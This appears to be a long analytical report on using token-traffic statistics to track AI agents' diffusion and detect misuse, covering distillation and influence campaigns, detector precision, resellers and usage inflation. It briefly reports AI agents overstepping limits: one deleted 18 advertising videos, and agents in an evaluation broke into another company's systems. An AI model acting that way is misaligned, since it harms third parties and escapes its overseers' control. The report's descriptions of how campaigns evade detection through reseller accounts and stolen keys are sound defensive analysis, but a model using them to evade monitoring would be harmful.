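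Risk depends on what the agent is allowed to change. Suppose one agent rewrites a program on a test machine, using 5 million tokens over 100 steps, and another reads an invoice and pays it from the firm's bank account, using 30,000 tokens over three steps. The first uses 167 times as many tokens, but a developer can delete its work. 凤凰网 reports that an agent deleted 18 videos from an advertising account and nobody noticed for a day. Deletions like these need very few tokens and would not show up in any traffic chart.

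Volume matters once the mix of actions is known. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post on the autonomy study, reports the study's averages that people supervised 73% of agents' actions in some way and that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. The post warns that such averages can hide the dangerous cases, and that Anthropic couldn't tell real use from security exercises. At a rate of 0.8%, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones, and ten million would include 80,000. The calculation fails if the rate changes as agents move into new kinds of work, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

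Some better measures would not require anyone to read the text. Requests to a model normally mark which parts came from the user and which from tools, so a router could count how many times a program calls the model between user messages. Long runs of calls would suggest that an agent is working alone. However, programs can also write messages in the user's name, and a user's click to approve an action would not appear in the traffic. The makers of agent software could fill that gap by reporting how many actions ran without approval, broken down by type of tool.

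## Detecting misuse campaigns

Organised misuse can involve millions of requests and still not be visible in a platform's total traffic. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns against its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the campaigns produced over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and the model's answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

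### A 3% bump

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, so comparing the campaigns with traffic figures requires an assumption. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens and all of them happened in the same week, the campaigns would have used

16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens.

OpenRouter handled 21.5 trillion agentic tokens in February 2026, or about 5.4 trillion a week. The campaigns would have added 3% to that. But weekly growth in agentic tokens on OpenRouter has a standard deviation of about 36%, according to Borri and colleagues, so a 3% rise would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

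The comparison is only illustrative, because the traffic went to Anthropic, directly or through cloud companies. Anthropic's own weekly totals may be steadier than OpenRouter's. The exchanges may also have been longer than 10,000 tokens. At 61,007 tokens, the average for a coding request on OpenRouter, the campaigns would have added 18%, still only about half a standard deviation. But counting all the exchanges in one week makes the campaigns look more visible than they were. To stand out by two standard deviations, a campaign would have to roughly double a week's agentic traffic. At 10,000 tokens each, that would take about 570 million exchanges, 35 times as many as the three campaigns combined.

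Volume per account is not a much better signal. The campaigns averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account over their whole duration. An ordinary coding agent that sends a request every 8.5 seconds, the median gap for agentic keys on OpenRouter, would make 670 requests in about an hour and a half.

### What connected the accounts

Many of the prompts looked harmless. Anthropic gives an example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A single request like this would not indicate misuse, but Anthropic describes variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

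Repetition alone doesn't prove misuse. A university that tests Claude on 10,000 mathematics problems sends many similar prompts, but it would normally do so under its own name. The distillation campaigns used accounts that supposedly belonged to unrelated customers, and Anthropic traced them through features the accounts shared.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with just over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Request metadata then led Anthropic to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts. These accounts were of several types and reached Claude by different routes, which made them harder to link. Anthropic attributed them to Moonshot because the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff there.

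MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic identified it from metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Across the three campaigns, Anthropic also compared network addresses. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Traffic totals for each model would hardly have revealed this shift, because legitimate customers also rush to try a new model. The shift is much more informative among accounts an investigator has already linked, since thousands of independent customers are unlikely to make the same change on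 the same day.

The accounts mostly came from resellers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so proxy services buy access under false identities and resell it. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it with another. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and carried requests from unrelated customers alongside the distillation traffic.

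Shared payment methods and addresses may show that 20,000 accounts belong to one reseller, but not which of the reseller's customers sent a given request. Identifying the company behind the requests requires more evidence.

### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes much larger campaigns. The averages in the last column assume that the exchanges were spread evenly over each period.

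| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, more than | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February figure. Anthropic can count only what it detects, and it strengthened its detection software during the year, so the increase doesn't show that distillation itself grew twelvefold. Anthropic detected 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks in July as in DeepSeek's whole earlier campaign. DeepSeek may have expanded its efforts, Anthropic may have missed most of the earlier exchanges, or both.

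The figures for Alibaba show how much such counts can change. In June, Anthropic told two U.S. senators that people linked to Alibaba had made over 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges in the table came in the eight weeks after 5 June. Otherwise, Anthropic later found that more of the earlier traffic was Alibaba's.

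Alibaba's campaign would have been even harder to see in total traffic than the earlier ones. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so a week at that rate would have exceeded the three February campaigns combined. But OpenRouter's agentic traffic had grown sevenfold by July. Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, a week at the campaign's peak rate would have equaled less than 0.6% of that traffic.

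A limit on requests per account would not have separated these campaigns from normal use. At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts each sent up to about 860 exchanges a day, which is heavy but plausible use for a developer with a coding agent. Moonshot's accounts could be much less active. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day.

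The forwarded requests came from people with real tasks who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Each request would look like normal use on its own, because only its route was unusual. Some of the traffic forwarded by Moonshot and other companies came through routers popular in the United States and Europe. A router would have recorded such a request as use of a Chinese model, while Anthropic recorded it as use of Claude.

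SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought some of its training data from vendors, who had collected transcripts from people using Claude through intermediaries. In Anthropic's records, the requests for this data therefore came from those people, not from SenseTime. But SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, which left separate records.

Detection did not always stop a campaign. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one by one. It can also require the holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity.

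### How strong the accusations are

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. Its attributions depend largely on account records that outsiders cannot inspect. They may still be right, and some of the evidence, such as metadata that matches named employees, would be hard to explain innocently. But "high confidence" is Anthropic's own judgment, and the exchange counts are best read as its own estimates.

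The U.S. government made similar accusations in September. In a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They said the companies had targeted variants of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude.

The agencies' support makes the general accusation more credible, though they may have relied partly on information from the AI companies. Some of their details are wrong. For example, they list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

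Whether traffic counts as illicit also depends on the provider. 台灣產經新聞網 cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google legally sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic bars such subsidiaries. The same firm could therefore send identical prompts to two providers and violate the terms of only one.

### Campaigns with hardly any traffic

Influence operations may need very few requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators wrote under the names of seven invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, six or seven a month. A single busy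 programmer could easily have used more tokens than the operators, even if they generated several drafts of each article, pitches to editors and batches of social media comments.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. But they mostly used it to write reports on their work for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Those reports gave OpenAI information that token counts could not have provided, namely the operation's aims and claimed successes, which it could then compare with what had appeared online.

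Other operators have given themselves away in the same way. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese-origin influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to keep the operation secret. Anthropic found that three Iranian operators had hidden their locations with foreign phone numbers and VPNs but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude.

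An operation in Bangladesh shows how little traffic an automated campaign may need. One man used a program to have Claude write fake news in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, spread over 29 accounts. If each batch took 10,000 tokens, the total would be about a million tokens, roughly as many as 21 average requests for agent tasks on OpenRouter.

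Providers don't always reveal what first drew their attention to a case. The table gives what they have said.

| Case | Scale | What raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Three distillation campaigns, February 2026 | 16 million exchanges, 24,000 accounts | Traffic patterns across accounts, together with the structure and subject of the prompts |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | One account | A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner |
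| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | One account, at least 8,913 articles | An investigation of influence operations in the region; near-identical articles appeared within three minutes of each other |
| Election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | One account, about 1,000 fake profiles on X | Anthropic's internal detection, type not specified |
| Russian state media | Four accounts | Anthropic's internal detection, type not specified |
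| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 accounts | Anthropic's internal investigation |
| Research to make a virus more dangerous | Began with one grant application | Content: a classifier for biological risks blocked the request |
| Russian and Iranian operations reported by OpenAI | Nearly 100 articles in the Iranian case | Not given in Antoniuk's report; the published evidence is mostly content |

Traffic patterns clearly played a leading part only in the distillation cases. For the French network, what mattered was when articles appeared on public websites, not when requests were sent to Claude. However, the table can't show how often each method works in general, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and nobody knows how many campaigns escaped detection.

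A content alarm can also uncover much more than the request that triggered it. In the virus case, the blocked application led investigators to a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists and sent their requests through a service that did not retain content. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

Cyber intrusions fall between the two extremes. They may involve many agents and long sessions, but so does ordinary software development. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it had found through automated safeguards and investigators. It doesn't say how many each found, and its September write-ups of individual intrusions describe what the attackers did but not what led to their detection.

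Stolen API keys make intrusions harder to spot. A French-speaking activist who broke into the systems of political parties and media organisations used only stolen keys for a month, so the activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. Linking accounts by payment method would lead investigators to those owners instead of the activist. The owners may be best placed to report the misuse, because only they know which requests their own software should have sent.

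Checking the content of exchanges can also fail to reveal misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them over two weeks in April 2026. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary roleplay app, and no single exchange showed that the studio advertised the service as fully human. The operation generated about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, and most of its accounts belonged to reseller networks. Anthropic notes that general account-abuse detection often catches such accounts without anyone having to recognise the fraud.

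### One correct flag in a hundred

Misuse is rare, so even a good detector is mostly wrong when it flags an account, as in the earlier example of a platform with a million accounts. The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

precision = (*p* × *h*) ÷ (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

where *p* is the share of accounts that are malicious, *h* is the share of malicious accounts that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. In that example, 1 account in 10,000 was malicious and the false-positive rate was 1%. A detector that catches 95% of the malicious accounts, instead of 90%, still has a precision of only 0.94%, or about 1 correct flag in 100.

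Catching more of the malicious accounts barely improves precision, which would be only 0.99% even if the detector caught all of them. Reducing only the false-positive rate, from 1% to 0.01%, would raise precision to 49%. But such a low rate is difficult to reach with the signs available for a single account. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. A start-up whose product has just become popular could show all three signs.

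Grouping accounts can solve much of this problem. Suppose a platform uses shared payment methods and addresses to sort its million accounts into 50,000 groups of 20, and the 100 malicious accounts form five of these groups. The platform investigates a group only if the same detector flags at least five of its members. All five malicious groups will almost certainly meet that condition. If the detector's mistakes are independent, an innocent group has about a 1 in 730,000 chance of meeting it. On average, the platform would investigate fewer than 0.1 innocent groups, and precision would be almost 99%.

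The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that errors on different accounts are independent. If a translation company runs the same program on 20 accounts and the detector wrongly flags one of them as a distiller, it will probably flag the other 19 too. If this happened to 1 in 1,000 innocent groups, the platform would investigate 50 innocent groups along with the five malicious ones, and precision would drop to 9%. At 1 in 100, precision would fall back to about 1%.

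Even then, grouping would save work, because investigators would examine some 500 groups instead of about 10,000 accounts. They could also ask better questions about a group than about a single account, such as why 20 supposed strangers pay with the same card. But groups drawn around a reseller will include its other customers, and banning the whole group would cut them off too.

Grouping accounts does little to help detect an operation that uses only one, like several of the influence operations above. To detect those, a provider needs to examine content or get a lead from outside.

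### Sharing indicators between companies

An outside lead works by changing *p*. Suppose another company shares a list of network addresses that a campaign has used, and 1,000 of the platform's million accounts match it, including all 100 malicious ones. Then 1 in 10 matching accounts is malicious, compared with 1 in 10,000 across the platform. The same detector would flag 95 of the malicious accounts and 9 harmless ones, for a precision of 91%. If only half of the malicious accounts matched the list, most of the flags would still be correct, but the platform would miss more than half of the campaign.

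Companies have good reason to share findings about misuse, because it often crosses platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages. The dating-app studio, for example, used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and short replies. Anthropic passed its findings to the companies concerned.

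One provider can sometimes see signs of an attack on another. According to Anthropic, researchers at Zhipu ran a distillation campaign against the top model of another American company and used Claude mainly to grade that model's answers. That company could see requests for solutions to security exercises, while Anthropic could see the grading. Either part could pass for ordinary research, but together they look much more like an effort to produce training data.

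OpenAI found signs that Russian operators using its models in Latin America belonged to an organisation called Politology. Anthropic linked an account in the Central African Republic to the same organisation. Each company could observe only the part of Politology's work that passed through its own models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now cooperate against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft, according to 台灣產經新聞網. The NSA, CISA and FBI also want model providers, cloud companies and routers to compare activity to expose campaigns spread among them. Including routers would be useful because they know which customer sent a request, while the model provider may see only the router's name.

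Sharing indicators can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly lists the address of a VPN that thousands of people use, other companies may flag the VPN's innocent users too. Those flags can then look like independent confirmation, although they all come from the same list. A company that receives an indicator therefore needs to know what evidence supports it and whether other companies reporting the same actor identified that actor independently.

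## Missing and inflated traffic

*A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens over 30 days in early 2026. OpenRouter processed 76.9 trillion in March. If Meta bought its tokens directly from AI developers, as large companies usually do, OpenRouter's statistics missed all of them. Meta's own count probably overstated how many tokens its employees' work required, because they were competing on a leaderboard to use the most.

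### Models on private hardware

No router or provider records requests to open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Sokhansanj (2025) notes in *AI Goes Off the Grid* that researchers have used such models to anonymise radiology reports, and that lawyers can use them without showing clients' documents to an outside company. The paper argues that AI regulation relies on providers that can monitor use and enforce limits, and breaks down when users control the model themselves.

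Nobody appears to have reliably measured how much inference happens this way. Sites that distribute models can count downloads, but one download may lead to a single test or to years of heavy use. Chip makers know how many chips they have sold, but not what buyers run on them. A statistics office could ask firms directly, but criminals would be unlikely to answer.

This gap is serious for misuse because a user can remove a local model's safeguards, and no provider has logs to search afterwards. By the earlier estimate, the fake-news operation in Bangladesh needed roughly a million tokens, which a home computer writing 50 tokens a second could produce in under six hours. Distillation campaigns can't move to private hardware, because their purpose is to collect the outputs of closed models. The largest open-weight models need several servers, which their operators have to rent or buy and which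 somebody could trace. The gap is therefore widest for small models and for misuse that needs little text.

### Direct contracts

Companies that buy directly from a developer account for far more tokens than routers do. OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs call its models, averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. That was roughly 12 times OpenRouter's daily average for the month. The seller and the customer both know how many tokens are used under each contract, but usually neither publishes the number.

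The omission matters most for tracking diffusion, because automation could affect the most jobs at large employers. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), a Bain consultant describes clients whose token costs double almost every other month, often at companies with 20,000 developers. A labour ministry that relied on router data would miss nearly all of these companies. The omission matters less for misuse, since the provider has the records and can suspend the account.

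### Use inside AI laboratories

AI developers also run models they have not released. They can measure this use themselves, a cloud company may know how busy its rented chips are, and an outside evaluator knows only what the developer shares. Very few figures are public. Munis reports one from OpenAI's internal leaderboard, where the top user consumed 210 billion tokens in one week of March 2026. This one employee's use equals 1.2% of what OpenRouter processed in an average week that month. The figure doesn't show which models the employee used or for what.

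Of all the missing traffic, internal use by AI laboratories probably matters most for the gravest risks. Laboratories run their strongest models internally first, often before outsiders have tested them, and use them to help build the next ones. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into another company's systems the month before. No public traffic statistic would have shown this. A steep rise in a laboratory's internal token total would suggest that agents were taking over more of its research, though it wouldn't show what they were doing. A regulator that could obtain only one of the missing series should probably ask for internal use.

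### What resellers do to the statistics

Resellers like those that supplied accounts for the distillation campaigns also serve ordinary customers, often at lower prices than the developer charges. *Dark Token Economy*, a description of this market by the security vendor SOCRadar, mentions two practices that distort usage statistics. Some resellers split one paid subscription among several users, whom the provider then counts as one. Others collect large numbers of free-trial accounts. If they spread requests across these accounts, one heavy user can look like dozens of light ones.

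Suppose 1,000 people in a country where a provider doesn't sell access use a reseller with 200 accounts registered in Germany. The provider records 200 users in Germany and none in the country where the people live. The effect on a national index can be large if the country of registration is small. A country with 0.1% of the world's working-age population and 0.3% of a model's use has a value of 3 on an index like Anthropic's. If resellers registered there add another 0.2% of the world's use, the value rises to 5, although nobody in the country has changed their behaviour.

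Time of day can help identify resold traffic. An account registered in Germany that is busiest during the German night may be serving people elsewhere, though a German company that runs its agents overnight would produce the same pattern.

Resale can also distort statistics on which models people use. Some resellers secretly swap in a cheaper model than the customer ordered, and SOCRadar cites an audit of 17 such services by the German research centre CISPA that found this to be common. A survey of users would then misreport which model ran, although the provider's records would be correct. Resale affects token totals least, because the model still has to process every request.

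### Free and anonymous models

On 20 August 2026, a free coding model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter. Its OpenRouter listing, *Ox Alpha*, attributes it only to a third-party provider that chose to remain anonymous during the preview. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that OpenCode, a program for coding with agents, offered the model on the same day and advertised a capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day. That daily capacity was more than OpenRouter's entire traffic for the week.

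DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026) reports that Ox Alpha, a free model, processed 11.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in three days, enough to share first place for the week. The platform's traffic rose by 24% that week, to 93.4 trillion tokens, but would have risen by 9% without Ox Alpha's tokens. The model probably added less traffic than the difference between these figures, because some users would otherwise have sent the same requests to another model.

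A month later, another anonymous model, Space Bunny Alpha, reached nearly 14 trillion tokens in under a week, according to China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026). It was free for a limited time. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (2026) puts OpenRouter's traffic growth that week at 13.2%, but without Space Bunny it was only 2%. Analysts also can't assign an anonymous model's tokens to a country until someone claims the model. Testers did find a strong clue to Space Bunny's developer, because its token counts matched those of MiniMax's models on all 50 strings they tried.

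Giving a model away to attract customers is legitimate, and the resulting use is real, but demand at a price of zero is a poor guide to demand at any other price. MiniMax's model lost about 55% of its weekly tokens when the free period ended, falling from 13.7 trillion to 6.23 trillion, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*. Ox Alpha, which turned out to be an early version of Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash, did better. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨智谱、DeepSeek、腾讯“近身肉搏”，韩国首现上榜选手* reports that the named version doubled its tokens to 12.4 trillion in the week to 6 September, after the free test had ended. Even so, its daily average was less than half of what Ox Alpha had reached in August.

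Free offers also cast doubt on whether the rise of Grok Code Fast 1, described earlier, reflected new demand. Max Woolf, on his blog minimaxir (2026), attributes a spike in the model's use in September 2025 to the coding app Kilo Code, which was offering it for free. Some of those requests may have come from people who would not have paid to use any model.

Woolf mainly examined Tencent's Hy3 preview, which in May 2026 was processing over 50% more tokens on OpenRouter than Claude, though hardly anyone was discussing it online. Its traffic did not drop sharply when it stopped being free around 8 May. Hy3 was no better than similar models in Woolf's informal tests, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was cheaper, with caching bringing its effective input price on DeepSeek's own servers down to about half of Hy3's. The five apps that used Hy3 most accounted for less than 1% of its traffic, and only one company,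 SiliconFlow, hosted it. Woolf's best guess was that one large app, unconnected with Tencent, was using Hy3 to process data. There is no evidence of manipulation in the public data, but nobody can tell from them whether one customer or 10,000 had chosen the model.

### Contests for the most tokens

The best-documented cases of deliberate inflation come from inside companies. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an internal leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers looked at the counts anyway.

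Meta's leaderboard, which an employee built independently, awarded titles such as "Token Legend". The top user reached 281 billion tokens in 30 days. Using that many takes money more than skill, since about 11 agents running around the clock would do it at the average size and pace of agentic requests on OpenRouter in October. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software developers, describes the work of those near the top as throwaway and wasteful, which anyone who read their prompts could see.

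Roytburg connects these contests with Goodhart's law, which holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before the leaderboards, an employee with a very high token count was probably doing a lot of work with AI, because there was little other reason to use so many tokens. The leaderboards gave employees another reason, so managers could infer less about the work from the same count. Token counts are especially easy to raise without doing anything useful. If the 20-turn agent described earlier runs for another 20 turns without achieving anything, its input tokens still rise 3.4-fold.

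The law also applies when the target is a low number. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting employees' use of AI, and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. Uber had spent its whole AI budget for the year by early July, according to Fortune (2026). In October, Amazon's new engineering guidelines warned that using more tokens does not mean delivering more value (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*). An employee who reaches a limit may switch to a cheaper model, trim the context or use a personal account. The company's count then falls even if the employee depends on AI as much as before.

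These changes in management fashion may affect the trends that analysts watch. According to ABC News, the enthusiasm for high token use increased revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenRouter tentatively links the decline in that enthusiasm to the autumn lag in spending described earlier. Someone who saw only the totals might mistake the boom for faster adoption and the slowdown for disappointment with the models.

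### Rankings as advertising

Developers also quote usage figures in their marketing. When MiniMax announced M3.1 Flash in October, it said the model's early version had processed over 200 trillion tokens under the anonymous name Space Bunny, according to 爱范儿's *全网霸屏的神秘太空兔揭晓，来自MiniMax新模型* (2026).

OpenRouter's traffic accounts for at most a little over half of that number. Space Bunny processed 13.9 trillion tokens there in its first week, and *周Token消耗榜丨阶跃星辰冲进前四* (张, 2026) reports 4.2 trillion for the week to 11 October, as the novelty wore off. Figures for the other two weeks before the announcement are missing. But according to DoNews, no model had taken more than about a quarter of OpenRouter's weekly tokens before November, so those two weeks add at most about 90 trillion combined. Much of the rest may have come through OpenCode, where *MiniMax认领Space Bunny，M3.1 Flash即将正式发布* (陈, 2026)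 reports that Space Bunny also topped the daily ranking within three days. MiniMax's number may well be correct, but readers can't verify it from the public rankings, and the tokens were free on OpenRouter.

China Daily presented OpenRouter's weekly ranking as "global AI usage", although the platform carries only a small share of the world's tokens. Such publicity gives developers a reason to try to raise their models' rank, which they can do legitimately by offering a free trial.

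A developer could also inflate its traffic by paying for requests to its own model. minimaxir considers Hy3's steady paid traffic to be organic or "very expensive to fake", but faking it might cost less than that suggests. In the week to 11 October, 8.84 trillion tokens were enough for fourth place. At Hy3's effective price in May, $0.034 per million input tokens, that many would cost about $300,000. A developer that hosted the model itself would get back all but the router's fee, around $17,000 at 5.5%, though it would also have to pay for the computation. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, and Tencent did not host Hy3 on OpenRouter.

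### Defences and their costs

Counting only paid requests, as Borri and colleagues do, is the simplest way to stop giveaways from inflating the traffic figures. It would have kept Ox Alpha and Space Bunny out of the growth figures. But it understates diffusion because it leaves out students and others who use free models because they can't afford to pay. It also gives less advance warning. Developers were using the model behind Ox Alpha heavily in August, and a paid-only count would have missed all of that early use. Publishing the paid and free totals separately would avoid most of these problems.

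Publishing spending alongside token counts makes a free model easy to spot, because it has many tokens and no revenue. It doesn't reveal usage inflated by contests, since Meta had to pay for its employees' tokens whether they were useful or not. Outsiders may also have to estimate the spending. The Pragmatic Engineer values Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million. At the $5 per million that Munis uses for Claude Opus 4.6, they would cost about $300 million. If 90% of them were cached input at a tenth of that price, the total would be $57 million. A negotiated discount would lower any of these figures.

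A third option is to cap how much any one account can add to a total. Suppose a ranking counts at most 1 billion tokens a week from each account. A model whose only customer sends 5 trillion tokens then counts for only 1 billion, while a model with 50,000 customers who send 100 million each keeps its full 5 trillion. The ranking then reflects how many customers chose each model.

For early warning, however, this limit could be harmful because it would hide a single company that automated a huge operation overnight. It also counts a coding app with a million users as one customer, which is reasonable for measuring who chose the model but not for measuring how many people use it. Customers can also get around the limit by opening more accounts, as resellers already do. A router could instead leave the total unchanged and publish the number of API keys that have each spent at least $100 on a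 model. For Hy3, that number would have helped show whether the traffic came from one customer or thousands.

Auditors could also check token counts against computing capacity or electricity. Suppose Space Bunny uses 10 billion active parameters for each token. By the earlier approximation, processing 13.9 trillion tokens in five days without caching takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that takes about 1,600 chips, or 160 if 90% of the tokens come from the cache. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the chips need between 0.16 and 1.6 megawatts.

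A range this wide would expose only gross exaggeration. To narrow it, an auditor would need to know the model's size and cache rate, and have access to the machines or their power meters. An audit also would not detect traffic inflated by free trials or contests, because the chips did process those tokens.

Physical audits may be more useful for finding missing traffic. If a laboratory's chips draw far more power than its reported requests can explain, the extra power must go to training, internal use or unreported requests. To tell these apart, an auditor would need the laboratory's own records of what each group of chips was running.

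## Whether the data move early enough to warn

The agentic share of OpenRouter's tokens began rising in October 2025 and passed half by March 2026, but it gained less than two percentage points in October. An observer in early November would have needed a way to tell whether so small a rise was the start of a lasting change or noise.

### A simple alarm rule

Epidemiologists have the same problem with weekly counts of patients. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed a set of alarm rules for it, the Early Aberration Reporting System. According to *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, these rules are particularly useful when little past data is available, as is the case for agents. The simplest rule compares the newest count with the average of the last few. Pervaiz, Pervaiz and colleagues (2012), in *FluBreaks*,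 tested a version that looks back four weeks. With months instead of weeks, the rule is to raise an alarm if

*x* > *m* + 3*s*,

where *x* is this month's agentic share, *m* is the mean of the previous four months, and *s* is their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary.

The shares from June to September 2025 were 8.5%, 8.2%, 8.7% and 8.5%. Their mean is 8.475% and their standard deviation is 0.206 percentage points, so the threshold for October was 9.1%. October's share was 10.3%, which exceeded the threshold five months before the share passed 50%.

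| Month | Agentic share, % | Threshold, % | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 15.4 | 12.4 | Yes |
| June 2025 | 8.5 | 25.6 | No |
| September 2025 | 8.5 | 20.6 | No |
| October 2025 | 10.3 | 9.1 | Yes |
| November 2025 | 11.8 | 11.7 | Yes |
| December 2025 | 21.5 | 14.5 | Yes |
| January 2026 | 29.5 | 30.5 | No |
| February 2026 | 44.8 | 45.2 | No |
| March 2026 | 50.6 | 68.8 | No |

The May alarm was false, because the share fell back to 8.5% in June. The spike also kept the threshold above 20% while May was among the previous four months, so the share could have doubled that summer without an alarm.

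From January to September 2026 the rule gave no alarm, although the share rose from 29.5% to 76.8%. Pervaiz and colleagues explain that the start of a rise soon becomes part of the history that the rule uses for comparison, which increases both the mean and the standard deviation. One remedy is to leave out the most recent month when calculating them. The rule would then have given an alarm every month from November to March, but it would have missed October, because the calculation would still have included the May spike.

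### Why one success proves little

Anyone who picks this rule today knows that October mattered, and other reasonable choices would have worked less well. For example, the same rule applied to the number of agentic tokens instead of their share still gives the false alarm in May, then gives no alarm until December because the number had already been growing all summer.

A threshold of three standard deviations is also less strict when it is based on only four months of data. If the mean and standard deviation were known exactly, and the share varied randomly around a constant level following a normal distribution, a false alarm would occur about once in 740 months. Having to estimate both from four months raises the chance of a false alarm to about 3.7% a month, or one every 27 months. That may be acceptable for a single series, but an analyst who tracked 100 models or countries this way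 would get about four false alarms a month.

The event in this example, the share passing half, is also just a later part of the same series. A useful warning would come before an effect outside the platform, such as a change in hiring. There was also an earlier sign that agents were improving, because Anthropic announced Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September, a month before October's total was complete. OpenRouter could have calculated the alarm at the start of November 2025, but the monthly series used here appeared in a paper dated 24 November 2026.

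### Agents and job advertisements

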